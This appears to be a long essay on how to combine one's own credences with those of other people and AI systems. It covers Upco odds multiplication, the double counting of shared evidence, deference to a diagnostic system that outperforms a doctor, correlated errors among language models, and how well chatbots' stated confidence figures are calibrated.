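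Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, build on a result by Franz Dietrich about opinions on objective chances. For these opinions, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. Their draft *Pooling, Products, and Priors* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. You and a friend each toss it 20 times. You get 5 heads and your friend gets 15, so you think the bias is probably near one quarter, and your friend thinks it is probably near three quarters. If you average your probabilities for each possible bias, the result has two humps, as if the coin must be heavily biased one way or the other. If you multiply them, you get one hump around one half, which is what anyone should think after seeing all 40 tosses. Both methods give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, but averaging gives ten heads in a row a chance of almost 4%, while multiplying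 gives about 0.2%.

This works only if the tosses are independent once the bias is fixed and your friend started out treating every bias as equally likely. If she started with another opinion and you know what it was, you can divide it out. If you don't know what it was, it remains in the result, and multiplying makes sense only if you think her initial opinion deserved some weight.

### Two people who both say one in six

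You and a friend are about to roll a fair die, and each of you gives a six a probability of 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. Upco multiplies the two odds to get 1 to 25, which lowers your credence to 1/26, or less than 4%. That is absurd, because your friend has told you nothing new.

Someone raised an objection of this kind to *A new Heuristic to Update on the Credences of Others*, a summary of Upco on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reply was that the problem comes from lumping the other five faces together as "not a six". Upco's general form works with any number of alternatives. It multiplies the credences for each one and then renormalizes. If you apply it to all six faces separately, each stays at 1/6.

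This works for the fair die but not for a loaded one. Suppose you both know that a die lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Applying Upco to the six faces would raise your credence in a six from 1/2 to 5/6, although your friend has again told you nothing new. The underlying problem is that you both rely on the same fact and Upco counts it twice. If you divide by the shared prior, you stay at 1/6 for the fair die and at 1/2 for the loaded one.

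Conversation can turn separate evidence into shared evidence. Once the doctors who began at 0.6 and 0.8 have used Upco, both are at 0.857. If they asked each other again an hour later and multiplied their odds again, they would reach 36 to 1, or 0.973, without having learned anything new. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that you can prevent this by dividing out what you have already shared, but then you have to remember what each person has learned from you. The problem is worse when other people have shared evidence without you. Suppose you are at 0.8 and two friends with separate evidence are each at 0.6. Upco takes you to 0.9. If your friends have already used Upco with each other, each will report 0.69, and you will end up at 0.95 unless you know that they talked.

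In *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (*Episteme*), Mulligan considers this a fatal weakness. He finds it hard to imagine any real disagreement between people whose judgments are perfectly independent. Jurors hear the same evidence, philosophers have similar training, and weather forecasters use the same radar. In his main example, you and two equally successful gamblers are each 80% confident that a certain horse will win. You and one of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, while the other uses historical data. Upco would raise your credence to 94% whichever of them you spoke to. Mulligan thinks you should stay at 80% after hearing from the gambler who shares your method, and become more confident only when the one who uses data agrees.

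Mulligan prefers the formula from Genest and Schervish. You expected the gambler who shares your method to say 80%, so her report changes nothing. You expected the one with the data to say something like 40%, since 80% is extraordinarily high for any horse. With a λ of 0.3, his report of 80% raises your credence by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4), from 0.8 to 0.92. Mulligan chose these figures for illustration, and they can't be derived from the formula. A listener with a long record of her advisers' reports could estimate them, but without one she has to judge how much her advisers have in common, just as she would to correct Upco.

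Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest raising each adviser's odds to a power, such as one half for each of two advisers who always agree. But they use higher powers for greater expertise, and Mulligan objects to the result. If your probability is 40% and an expert with a power of 2 says 70%, you end up at 78%. That would be reasonable only if the expert was underrating her own evidence, and expertise alone gives you no reason to think so.

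The same criticism applies to the original dose case. Suppose both doctors use the same reference table, which has a 2% chance of being wrong. The doctor also has a 1% chance of making an arithmetic error, and her colleague has a 2% chance. Their credences are then 0.98 × 0.99 and 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.97 and 0.96, as before. When they arrive at the same dose, the doctor can nearly rule out an error in her arithmetic, but she has learned nothing about the table. Her credence should rise to about 0.98. Christensen was right that it should go up, but Upco's 0.9987 understates the chance of error by a factor of about 15.

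### Two forecasters who disagree

Suppose now that you have no opinion of your own to combine with someone else's. If you heard only one of two weather forecasters, Al or Bert, you would adopt his forecast. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that you can't coherently also plan to take a weighted average of their forecasts if you hear both, unless you are already certain that they will agree.

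To see why, suppose each forecaster always says either 60% or 80%. Al says 60%, and you think there is a one in four chance that Bert will say 80%. Your credence will be 0.6 if Bert also says 60%, and 0.7 if he says 80%. So after hearing only Al, your credence should be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.625. But you meant to copy Al, which would make it 0.6.

If Al's forecast is somewhere in the middle of the range, Bert's might be higher or lower, and the two effects could cancel out. Gallow shows that they can't do so for every forecast. To copy Al's forecast A and still average it with Bert's forecast B, you must expect B to equal A on average, whatever A is. It follows that the expected value of A × B is the same as that of A². By the same reasoning about Bert, it is also the same as that of B². The expected value of (A − B)² is then

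E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²) = 0

The average of a squared difference can be zero only if the difference is certain to be zero, so you must be certain that Al and Bert will agree. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved this for simple averages in 1995, and that Snow Zhang has extended it to any rule whose result always lies strictly between two differing forecasts.

Gallow would give up copying each forecaster individually. He argues that changing the weights wouldn't help in general, because in some cases merely assuming that you should assign probability x when both forecasters say x leads to a contradiction. He finds that assumption hard to deny, but the example of the two doctors gives us reason to deny it.

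Schwarz, in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, gives up averaging instead. If two investigators have examined different evidence and each is 80% confident that Jones committed a crime, he thinks you could reasonably be more than 80% confident. A small calculation shows how this removes the contradiction. Suppose rain is 50% likely to begin with, Al and Bert have separate evidence, and each is calibrated and says either 20% or 80%. By Upco, you should be at 0.94 if both say 80%, and at 0.5 if they disagree. If you have heard only Al's 80%, there is a 68% chance that Bert will say 80% too, so your credence should be

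0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80

You can therefore copy either forecaster when you hear only one. If you then heard the other, disagreement would pull you below 80%, but agreement would push you far enough above it to keep your expected probability at 80%. If you averaged their probabilities instead, agreement would leave you at 80%, so your expected probability would be lower. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove the general result for two experts who started with your prior and then gathered evidence that is independent given the truth. You can copy either expert alone, and when you hear both, you should multiply their odds and divide by the shared prior odds.

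Schwarz thinks no single rule settles every disagreement. He considers two probabilities that philosophers often tell you to copy, the objective chance of rain tomorrow and your own credence tomorrow. Suppose today's chance is 80%. You should side with your future self if tomorrow you are certain of rain because you can see it, but with the chance if you are still at 60% because you haven't looked outside. He gives a full set of probabilities on which you defer to the chance and to your future self separately but resolve their disagreements in different ways.

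### Asking a second chatbot

Suppose the ferry user now asks a second chatbot whether the boat runs on winter Sundays. She has no view of her own, and each chatbot is calibrated and gives the claim either 80% or 20%. How far a second "80%" should move her depends on whether the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. In the table, the second chatbot sometimes repeats what the first would say, and otherwise has separate evidence.

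| How often the second chatbot merely repeats the first | Her credence if both say 80% | If one says 80% and the other 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Half the time | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 80% of the time | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.80 | (cannot happen) |

The more often the second chatbot repeats the first, the less its agreement should raise your confidence in the answer. Its disagreement remains just as significant, because it can disagree only when it isn't repeating the first. A second opinion from a similar model is therefore better for finding doubtful answers than for confirming good ones.

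Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how closely different models' errors match. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by late 2026, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

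That figure is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have never communicated. Al and Bert have separate evidence, yet their errors would have a correlation of 0.64. Their Brier score would be 0.16, about the same as that of Claude, the most accurate of the three models. Only the excess over a figure like 0.64 suggests that the models share mistakes. A better sign is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A listener can't remove this kind of error by asking another model that makes it too.

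Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty, since two models can choose different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If 15 models made errors independently and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right on about 95% of questions.

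Two excellent models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, so that they wouldn't seem alike just because both were often right. This agreement was substantially higher among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. The ferry user would do better to check the second chatbot's source. If both chatbots relied on the same old timetable, she has only one piece of evidence, and calling the harbour office would help her more than asking a third chatbot.

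### Exchanging estimates until they agree

The doctors who multiplied their odds twice went wrong because they treated an old opinion as new evidence. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation between a person and a model that avoids this. Each day, a doctor and a model consider a new patient. The model has the patient's data, and the doctor has her own observations. The model states a probability, the doctor replies with hers, and the model revises its own. They continue until their probabilities differ by no more than a small amount ε, and then they learn the outcome.

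Neither party has to be a perfect Bayesian, but both must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. In each round, a party's probabilities must match how often the outcome occurs, even among just the cases where the other party has just stated a particular number. For example, among the patients for whom the model gave 60% and the doctor replied 80%, the outcome must occur 80% of the time. A doctor who counted the model's estimate twice would fail this test because her replies would be too extreme.

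The condition also explains why the conversation has to end. If the outcome occurs in 80% of those cases, the doctor's 80% has a lower average squared error than the model's 60%, by (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. In general, a reply that differs from the previous number by more than ε reduces the average squared error in those cases by more than ε². If more than a fraction δ of conversations were still unsettled, each round would reduce the error over all patients by more than ε²δ. The error can't exceed 1 at the start or fall below 0, so on all but a fraction δ of days the parties agree within

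1/(ε²δ) rounds

and their final numbers are more accurate than those either began with.

This limit covers the worst case, and it can be very loose. For agreement to within 10 percentage points on 90% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If the parties exchange only recommended actions, such as which treatment to give, the limit is 1/(εδ), where ε now measures how much worse each thinks the other's recommendation could be. With the same figures, that is 100 rounds.

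Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies its side of the condition, whoever it talks to. The doctor must satisfy her side herself. A Bayesian with a correct prior would do so automatically, but a real doctor would need to learn from experience how often the outcome follows each pair of numbers. If both state their probabilities in tenths, each round has 121 possible pairs, so she would need a great many patients.

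The guarantee for two Bayesians who share a correct prior covers a single conversation and holds with probability 1 − δ. It belongs to a line of work that began in 1976, when Robert Aumann proved that two such people can't disagree if each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on.

Agreement still doesn't mean they have combined everything they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example that fits the dose case. Suppose a dose is safe if and only if the patient has exactly one of two gene variants. Half of all patients have each variant, independently of the other. The doctor has tested for one variant and the model has data on the other. Knowing about only one variant, each puts the chance that the dose is safe at 50%, whatever the result. They agree immediately, although together they have enough information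 to be certain. Upco fails here too, since multiplying even odds by even odds gives even odds.

To rule out such cases, Collina and colleagues require that whenever some method using both parties' information predicts better than always stating the average, at least one party's information alone must also allow a prediction at least slightly better than the average. The gene example fails this requirement because neither party's information helps on its own. If the requirement holds, and neither party could improve her replies by making better use of her own information, the conversation leads to predictions as accurate as those of the best method, within a chosen class, for using both parties' information.

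They prove that once two Bayesians with a shared, correct prior agree, their prediction is at least about as accurate as the best linear formula that uses all their information. A linear formula adds up the separate pieces of information with fixed weights. The result needs no further assumption about the prior. In the gene example, the best such formula also gives 50% for every patient. To do better, the doctor and the model would have to tell each other which variants they had found.

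## A diagnostic system that outperforms the doctor: replace your judgment or add to it

A doctor usually reads a scan, forms an opinion, and then sees a single output from a diagnostic system. Few doctors can exchange probabilities with the system until their estimates match. Suppose the question is whether the patient has a tumour. On past patients, half of whom had one, the doctor was right 75% of the time and the system 90%. Both were as accurate on patients with tumours as on patients without. For a new patient, the doctor thinks there is a tumour, but the system's output is "no tumour".

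The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that when you recognise someone as an epistemic authority, her belief should replace your own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone better placed than you to find the truth on some subject. The main rival to preemptionism, the total evidence view, treats an authority's verdict as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI systems and defends a version of the total evidence view.

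### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for preemptionism comes from Joseph Raz's work on authority, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. If the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently, the results for 1,000 patients would be as follows.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 675 | 75 |
| Doctor wrong | 225 | 25 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 300 patients, and the system is right about 225 of them, or 75%. If the doctor always adopts its verdict, she will be right about 900 patients. Suppose she gives her own opinion some weight and sticks to it in 100 of the disagreements, with no special reason for choosing those. She will be right in about 25 of them and wrong in about 75, so her total will fall to about 850. The more often she does this, the closer she gets to the 750 she would have managed alone.

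The argument doesn't depend on the mistakes being independent. The system is right about 150 more patients than she is, so it must be right in 150 more of their disagreements than she is. Even if she were right about every patient the system got wrong, the system would be right in 250 of 350 disagreements, or 71%. If the two tended to make the same mistakes, it would be right in more than 75% of them.

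### Whether software can be an authority

Zagzebski had people in mind, and many definitions of an authority require beliefs or knowledge, which diagnostic software may not have. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes three options that Rico Hauswald considers. We could deny that AI systems are authorities, grant that they have mental states such as beliefs, or change the definition. Hauswald changes the definition because people's relations with AI systems closely resemble a novice's relations with an expert. On his account, you defer to a source when you take facts about it, such as its outputs, as indicators of truth that are strong enough for you to adopt the attitude they suggest.

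Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age, and so reduce authority to reliability. Mizrahi argues that language models don't deserve the status if they are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for its truth, or if nobody can hold them accountable for what they produce. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that high predictive accuracy amounts to expertise.

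The doctor can decide what to believe about her patient without settling this dispute. The track-record argument uses only the two success rates, so it also applies to tree rings. A forester who guesses a tree's age less accurately than a ring count does should go by the count, whether or not we call the rings an authority. Accountability matters when someone has to answer for a missed tumour, but lacking it doesn't make the system less accurate.

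### When an override helps

If the doctor could tell which 75 disagreements she was right about and override the system only in those, she would be right about 975 patients. But in a typical disagreement the odds are 3 to 1 against her, so an override is more likely to help than to hurt only if she has a sign that is more than three times as common in the disagreements she is right about as in those she is wrong about. The table compares some policies she might follow. In the third row, I assume that she feels sure of herself in 60% of the disagreements she is right about and 40% of those she is wrong about. In the fourth, she relies on a better sign, which occurs in 60% of the disagreements she is right about and 8% of the others.

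| When she overrides the system | Overrides that help | Overrides that hurt | Patients she is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| In a third of disagreements, at random | 25 | 75 | 850 |
| When she feels sure | 45 | 90 | 855 |
| When she has the better sign | 45 | 18 | 927 |
| Always | 75 | 225 | 750 |

The doctor feels sure only one and a half times as often when she is right as when she is wrong. That makes feeling sure a sign that she is right, but such a weak one that she loses accuracy by acting on it.

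People do seem to act on this sign. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 lay participants visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. The participants answered, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, still far below the AI's record. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered their odds of switching by about 42%.

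More generally, a preemptionist can argue that if the doctor can reliably recognise the system's mistakes by looking at the scan again, she is the better judge of those scans, and the system was never an authority on them. If she can't, she shouldn't override it. This is a good reply to a doctor who relies on a second look, but it doesn't cover one who knows something about the system or the patient that the scan doesn't show.

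### Lange's exceptions

Lange's view relies mostly on knowledge of this kind. He accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities but thinks preemptionism is more dangerous with them than with people. A user impressed by a system's record may assume that it has taken her reasons into account. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear warning signs. And a doctor who gives up her own reasons and accepts an unexplained verdict gets no other reasons in return. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise cites the opacity of AI systems as one reason to study how much they can contribute to knowledge.

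These objections suggest that the doctor might fail to notice when the system's record no longer applies if she defers to it, though they don't show that she would be right more often if she trusted herself. Lange therefore lists four conditions under which a user should not defer or should reconsider doing so. The medical examples are mine.

| Lange's condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | The developers tested it on adults, and the patient is a child |
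| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The hospital's log shows that it often misses small tumours |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A second system with an equally good record finds a tumour |
| The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | A blood test came back after the system read the scan |

The doctor can check the first three without being better than the system at reading scans. The fourth is harder to apply, because a doctor nearly always knows something about her patient that the software doesn't, and it matters how strong that evidence is. After the system's verdict, the odds of a tumour are 1 to 3. Suppose the blood test is positive for 80% of patients with a tumour and 5% of those without, and that its errors have nothing to do with the scan. A positive result is 16 times as probable if there is a tumour, so the odds become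 16 to 3, a probability of 84%, and she should override the system. If she had noticed only that the patient looked tired, and tiredness was twice as common among patients with tumours, the odds would be 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, and the system would still probably be right.

Lange suggests that a user with new evidence either give it to the system and ask for a new assessment or weigh it against the system's conclusion herself. The first option is Elga's advice about a guru, but a program has the advantage that it may be able to answer at once. The second requires the doctor to judge how strong her evidence is. She could learn how well she judges this by keeping a log of her overrides. If she were right in fewer than half of them, she would have done better to accept the system's conclusions.

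Under Lange's rule, the user defers when none of the four conditions holds. This fits poorly with his definition of the total evidence view, on which a user always combines the system's output with her own reasons. In practice, the rule seems close to a preemptionism that allows exceptions. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* partially defends such a view, on which one may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

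The conditions can also leave out a good reason for doubt. Suppose a colleague who is right 75% of the time reads the scan independently and also finds a tumour. Each doctor's opinion multiplies the odds of a tumour by 3, and the system's verdict divides them by 9, so the probability of a tumour is 50%. Neither doctor's reliability is comparable to the system's, but their two opinions together balance its verdict. Their combined opinions would count for less if the doctors had trained together and tended to misread the same scans.

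### Accepting the verdict without forgetting your own

The track-record argument concerns verdicts, which are either right or wrong. But the doctor's own opinion matters to how confident she should be, even when she has no reason to override the system. A preemptionist who hears "no tumour" from a system that is right 90% of the time would put the chance of a tumour at 10%, whatever she thought before. In the table of 1,000 patients, however, the chance is 25 in 700, or less than 4%, when the doctor agrees with the system, and 25% when she disagrees.

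This can change what the doctor should do. Suppose a biopsy would settle the question, and missing a tumour is five times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of a tumour is above one in six. If the doctor replaces her opinion with the system's, she will put that chance at 10% and won't order a biopsy. If she uses both opinions, she will put it at 25% and should order one, even though the system's verdict is probably right.

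Of 200 patients she suspects of having a tumour, 150 have one. If she orders a biopsy for all of them, 50 will be unnecessary. If she follows the system, she will order only 5 unnecessary biopsies but miss 15 tumours, which is as bad as 75 unnecessary biopsies. She would therefore do better to decide alone than to follow the system for these patients, even though it is right more often than she is. In the terms of the weather example, she doesn't totally trust the system once she has formed her own opinion.

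A position between preemptionism and the total evidence view chooses a rule by asking what would make the doctor's credence most accurate. If she were certain that the system was the better judge of this patient, she would adopt its probability. If she were certain that it wasn't, she would keep her own. In between, she can average the two:

new credence = w × system's probability + (1 − w) × her own

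where w is her credence that the system is the better judge. If she puts the chance of a tumour at 75%, the system puts it at 10%, and w is 0.9, her new credence is 16.5%. With a w of 1 she copies the system, as a preemptionist would. With any lower value, her own opinion still has some influence.

The formula also allows for Elga's point that you would stop trusting a forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants. Zagzebski makes a similar point about a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. In the formula, w is the patient's credence after hearing the advice, so it can fall sharply when the advice is absurd. But then he has used his own opinion about the pills to decide whether to trust the doctor, and it is hard to see why less extreme advice shouldn't also affect his trust a little.

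As with the two doctors and the dose, averaging goes wrong when the doctor and the system have separate evidence. In the tumour example, setting w to 1 would put her at 10% whenever the system found no tumour, although the record supports 25% when she disagrees with it. The formula suits a doctor who reads the same features of the scan as the system but less well, and whose opinion therefore adds nothing to its output.

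### When the system reports a probability

Suppose the system now attaches a well-calibrated probability to each verdict. It assigns 97.5% to its verdicts on 800 of the 1,000 patients and 60% to its verdicts on the other 200, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. If the doctor is right 75% of the time in both groups, the same 300 disagreements divide as follows.

| System's confidence in its verdict | Patients | System right | Disagreements the system wins | Disagreements the doctor wins |
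|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 800 | 780 | 195 | 15 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 30 | 60 |

When the system is only 60% confident, the doctor is right in two thirds of the disagreements. She should then trust her own judgment, and if she does so only for these patients, she will be right about 930 of the 1,000. Multiplying odds, as Upco does, gives the same result for a single patient. Her odds of 3 to 1 outweigh the system's 1.5 to 1, which leaves odds of 2 to 1 in her favour. She can identify these cases from the system's stated confidence, without a blood test or second look.

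Lange's complaint that AI systems show no hesitation therefore applies mainly to those that give bare verdicts, because a calibrated 60% is a clear sign of hesitation. A preemptionist could accept all of this by saying that the system isn't an authority on patients about whom it is only 60% confident. But copying the 60% would be a mistake, because when the doctor disagrees with such a verdict, it has only a one-third chance of being right.

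The advice to override depends on the doctor's accuracy on the hard cases, which her overall record of 75% doesn't measure. Scans that are difficult for the system may be difficult for her too. If she is right about only 60% of these 200 patients, she will be right in 48 of the disagreements and wrong in 48, so overriding won't improve accuracy. She needs a separate record of her accuracy on cases where the system is unsure.

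Her record may also get worse. Lange worries that experts who regularly defer to AI will lose their skills, and thinks his view reduces this danger because they must stay alert for exceptions. The reduction might be small, since a doctor whose system rarely meets one of the four conditions would mostly defer. A stated probability gives her a more regular reason to practise, because her opinion is most useful whenever the system's confidence is low.

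In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities helps people override it at the right times. They gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right 60% of the time. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and its probabilities for all the options were right 60.5% of the time, hardly better than the AI alone. They corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers but rejected 24.2% of its right ones, and because the AI was right more often than wrong, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

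Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the same group's answers, which used the AI's answer when its highest probability was well above the second highest and otherwise kept the person's. This gave 69.5% accuracy. It corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes, 31.2%, but rejected only 5% of its right answers. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about when to override the AI, and people had used it poorly. The comparison probably overstates the rule's advantage somewhat, since the researchers devised the rule afterwards and didn't test it on a new group.

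In a third experiment, 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw its probabilities got only 47.0% of the questions right, so they would have done better to accept every answer. Those who read the AI's explanations got 72.5% right. They accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. On the visual puzzles, people who read explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, but the differences between kinds of help were not statistically significant on those puzzles.

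One likely reason for the contrast is that a reader can check a verbal argument step by step, but an account of a visual pattern is harder to verify. The participants were lay people solving puzzles, so the percentages can't be applied to doctors. But a doctor who knows why the system found no tumour can at least check whether its reasoning covers the blood test, which she can't learn from its probability alone.

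## A chatbot that says "80% confident": what the number reports and how often it is right

A developer can test a diagnostic system on thousands of scans before a doctor relies on it. The ferry user's chatbot answers questions on every subject, and she doesn't know how often its earlier answers about timetables were right or where its "80% confident" came from. A language model can yield several confidence figures for the same answer, and these often differ.

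### Four numbers for one answer

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then choosing one. Researchers can use these token probabilities as a measure of confidence. If a question has two options, a and b, they look at the probability of "a" when the model is about to answer. But a token probability depends on the wording as well as the claim. Suppose the model gives 50% to "Yes", 30% to "It does" and 20% to "No". The answers that mean yes total 80%, but "Yes" alone has only 50%. A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and taking the probability of the token for "true".

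Another measure is how often repeated samples agree. If you ask the ferry question in ten separate chats and get "yes" in eight of them, the agreement is 80%. This takes ten times as much computing, and it measures only how consistent the model is, so a model that has learned a wrong timetable may repeat it every time.

Stated confidence, in words or digits, is part of the text the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reasoning model as writing its reasoning first, then an answer, then a number for the probability that the answer is correct. Because the number comes after the answer, it can depend on it.

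A corrected score takes one of these measures and adjusts it to fit a record. For token probabilities, the usual method is temperature scaling. If xᵢ is the model's raw score for option i, the corrected confidence is

exp(xᵢ/T) / Σ exp(xⱼ/T)

where researchers choose the value of T that best matches confidence to accuracy on a set of test questions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, arrived at a T of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on questions about the latitudes of cities. If the raw scores of two options differ by 6.6, the uncorrected confidence in the better one is 99.9%, and the corrected confidence is 88%.

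In an ordinary chat, the user sees only the stated number, and usually only if she asks for it. Companies often don't give access to their models' token probabilities. A product could compute a corrected score in the background and have the chatbot state it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of statement, which passes on an estimate made by a separate method, from one that makes and expresses the estimate at once. The user couldn't tell which she was getting, because both can appear as "80% confident".

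The difference matters because the measures can move in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four of them through the same short conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. As the user kept talking, the model's stated confidence fell, even when its accuracy was level or rising. The probability it assigned to the wording of its answer often rose on the same turns. P(True) barely moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer. After a single message from the user, stated confidence was better calibrated than before, while the wording's probability was worse calibrated. So a finding that a model's "confidence" is well calibrated may not apply to the number the ferry user sees.

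### Stated confidence and accuracy in recent models

Researchers usually measure a model's calibration by grouping its answers into bands of stated confidence, such as 80–89%, and averaging the gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each band.

Early results were poor. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%. That no longer holds for every model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) put 200 new multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions were split equally among mathematics, physical scenes, particular words in well-known texts, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

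Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said "25%" would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Claude's stated probabilities covered the whole range, and its answers were right more often when it stated higher ones. It was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%. It was also one of the newest, so a user can't assume a recent model is well calibrated.

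The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is larger on questions that take several steps. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one version the model had only the documents it needed, and in the other it had to find them among many more. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model had to state its chance of settling each one before it tried. The table compares average stated confidence with results.

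| Model and questions | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, only the relevant documents | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5, many other documents too | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, only the relevant documents | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, many other documents too | 98% | 79% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

On questions about the documents, Fable 5 was close to calibrated, while GPT-5.6 Sol stated almost the same confidence for every question. When Sol was given only the relevant documents, all 123 of its confidence figures were 90% or higher. It was right on every question that needed two linked look-ups, but on only 67% of those that needed five. A user who knew how many look-ups a question needed could have judged Sol's reliability better from that than from its stated confidence.

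The document results probably overstate the errors somewhat. Sánchez found that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 of about 1,470 answers from wrong to right. When the six models had many documents to search, 72% of the answers originally graded wrong had a stated confidence of 80% or more. Under a provisional regrading, only about half of the wrong answers did.

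The gap is much larger for the conjectures, but the model had chosen them itself. Khaitan and colleagues asked it for 100 open problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. If its estimates vary at random around the right values, a list of problems with high estimates will contain many overestimates. This selection could explain part of the gap between 62% and 10%, though we can't tell from the study how much. The model still did better on the problems it rated highest, solving 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not as probabilities of success.

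Errors in stated confidence also vary by subject. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found larger errors in logic and mathematics than in trivia. On logic questions, GPT-5.4's confidence before solving had an average gap of 0.48. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap rose from 0.34 before solving to 0.47 afterwards. Working through the questions raised its confidence but made that confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This counts against trusting the number more after the model has reasoned at length.

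Sometimes the number carries almost no information about whether the answer is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify the answer written by a seventeen-year-old. The correlation between stated confidence and being right was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, which had done fairly well on the documents. It was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, which were more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence was 88% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the six models, stated confidence was a better guide to which model gave the answer than to whether the answer was right.

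### How the question changes the number

The stated number also depends on how you ask for it. Jhang described everyday scenes to models and asked how likely a further statement about each scene was to be true. Sometimes he asked for one probability, and sometimes for five estimates with weights, which he combined into a weighted average. Because he supplied the statements, the results apply only indirectly to a model's confidence in its own answers.

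When asked for one estimate, GPT-6.1 Sol gave an extreme answer (at most 5% or at least 95%) about 25% of the time. The share fell to 14% when the model was asked for five estimates. For OLMo 2, a small open model, it fell from 42% to 5%. Asking for five estimates reduced the number of extreme answers in all 15 set-ups that Jhang tested formally, with the same scenes and statements used for both requests.

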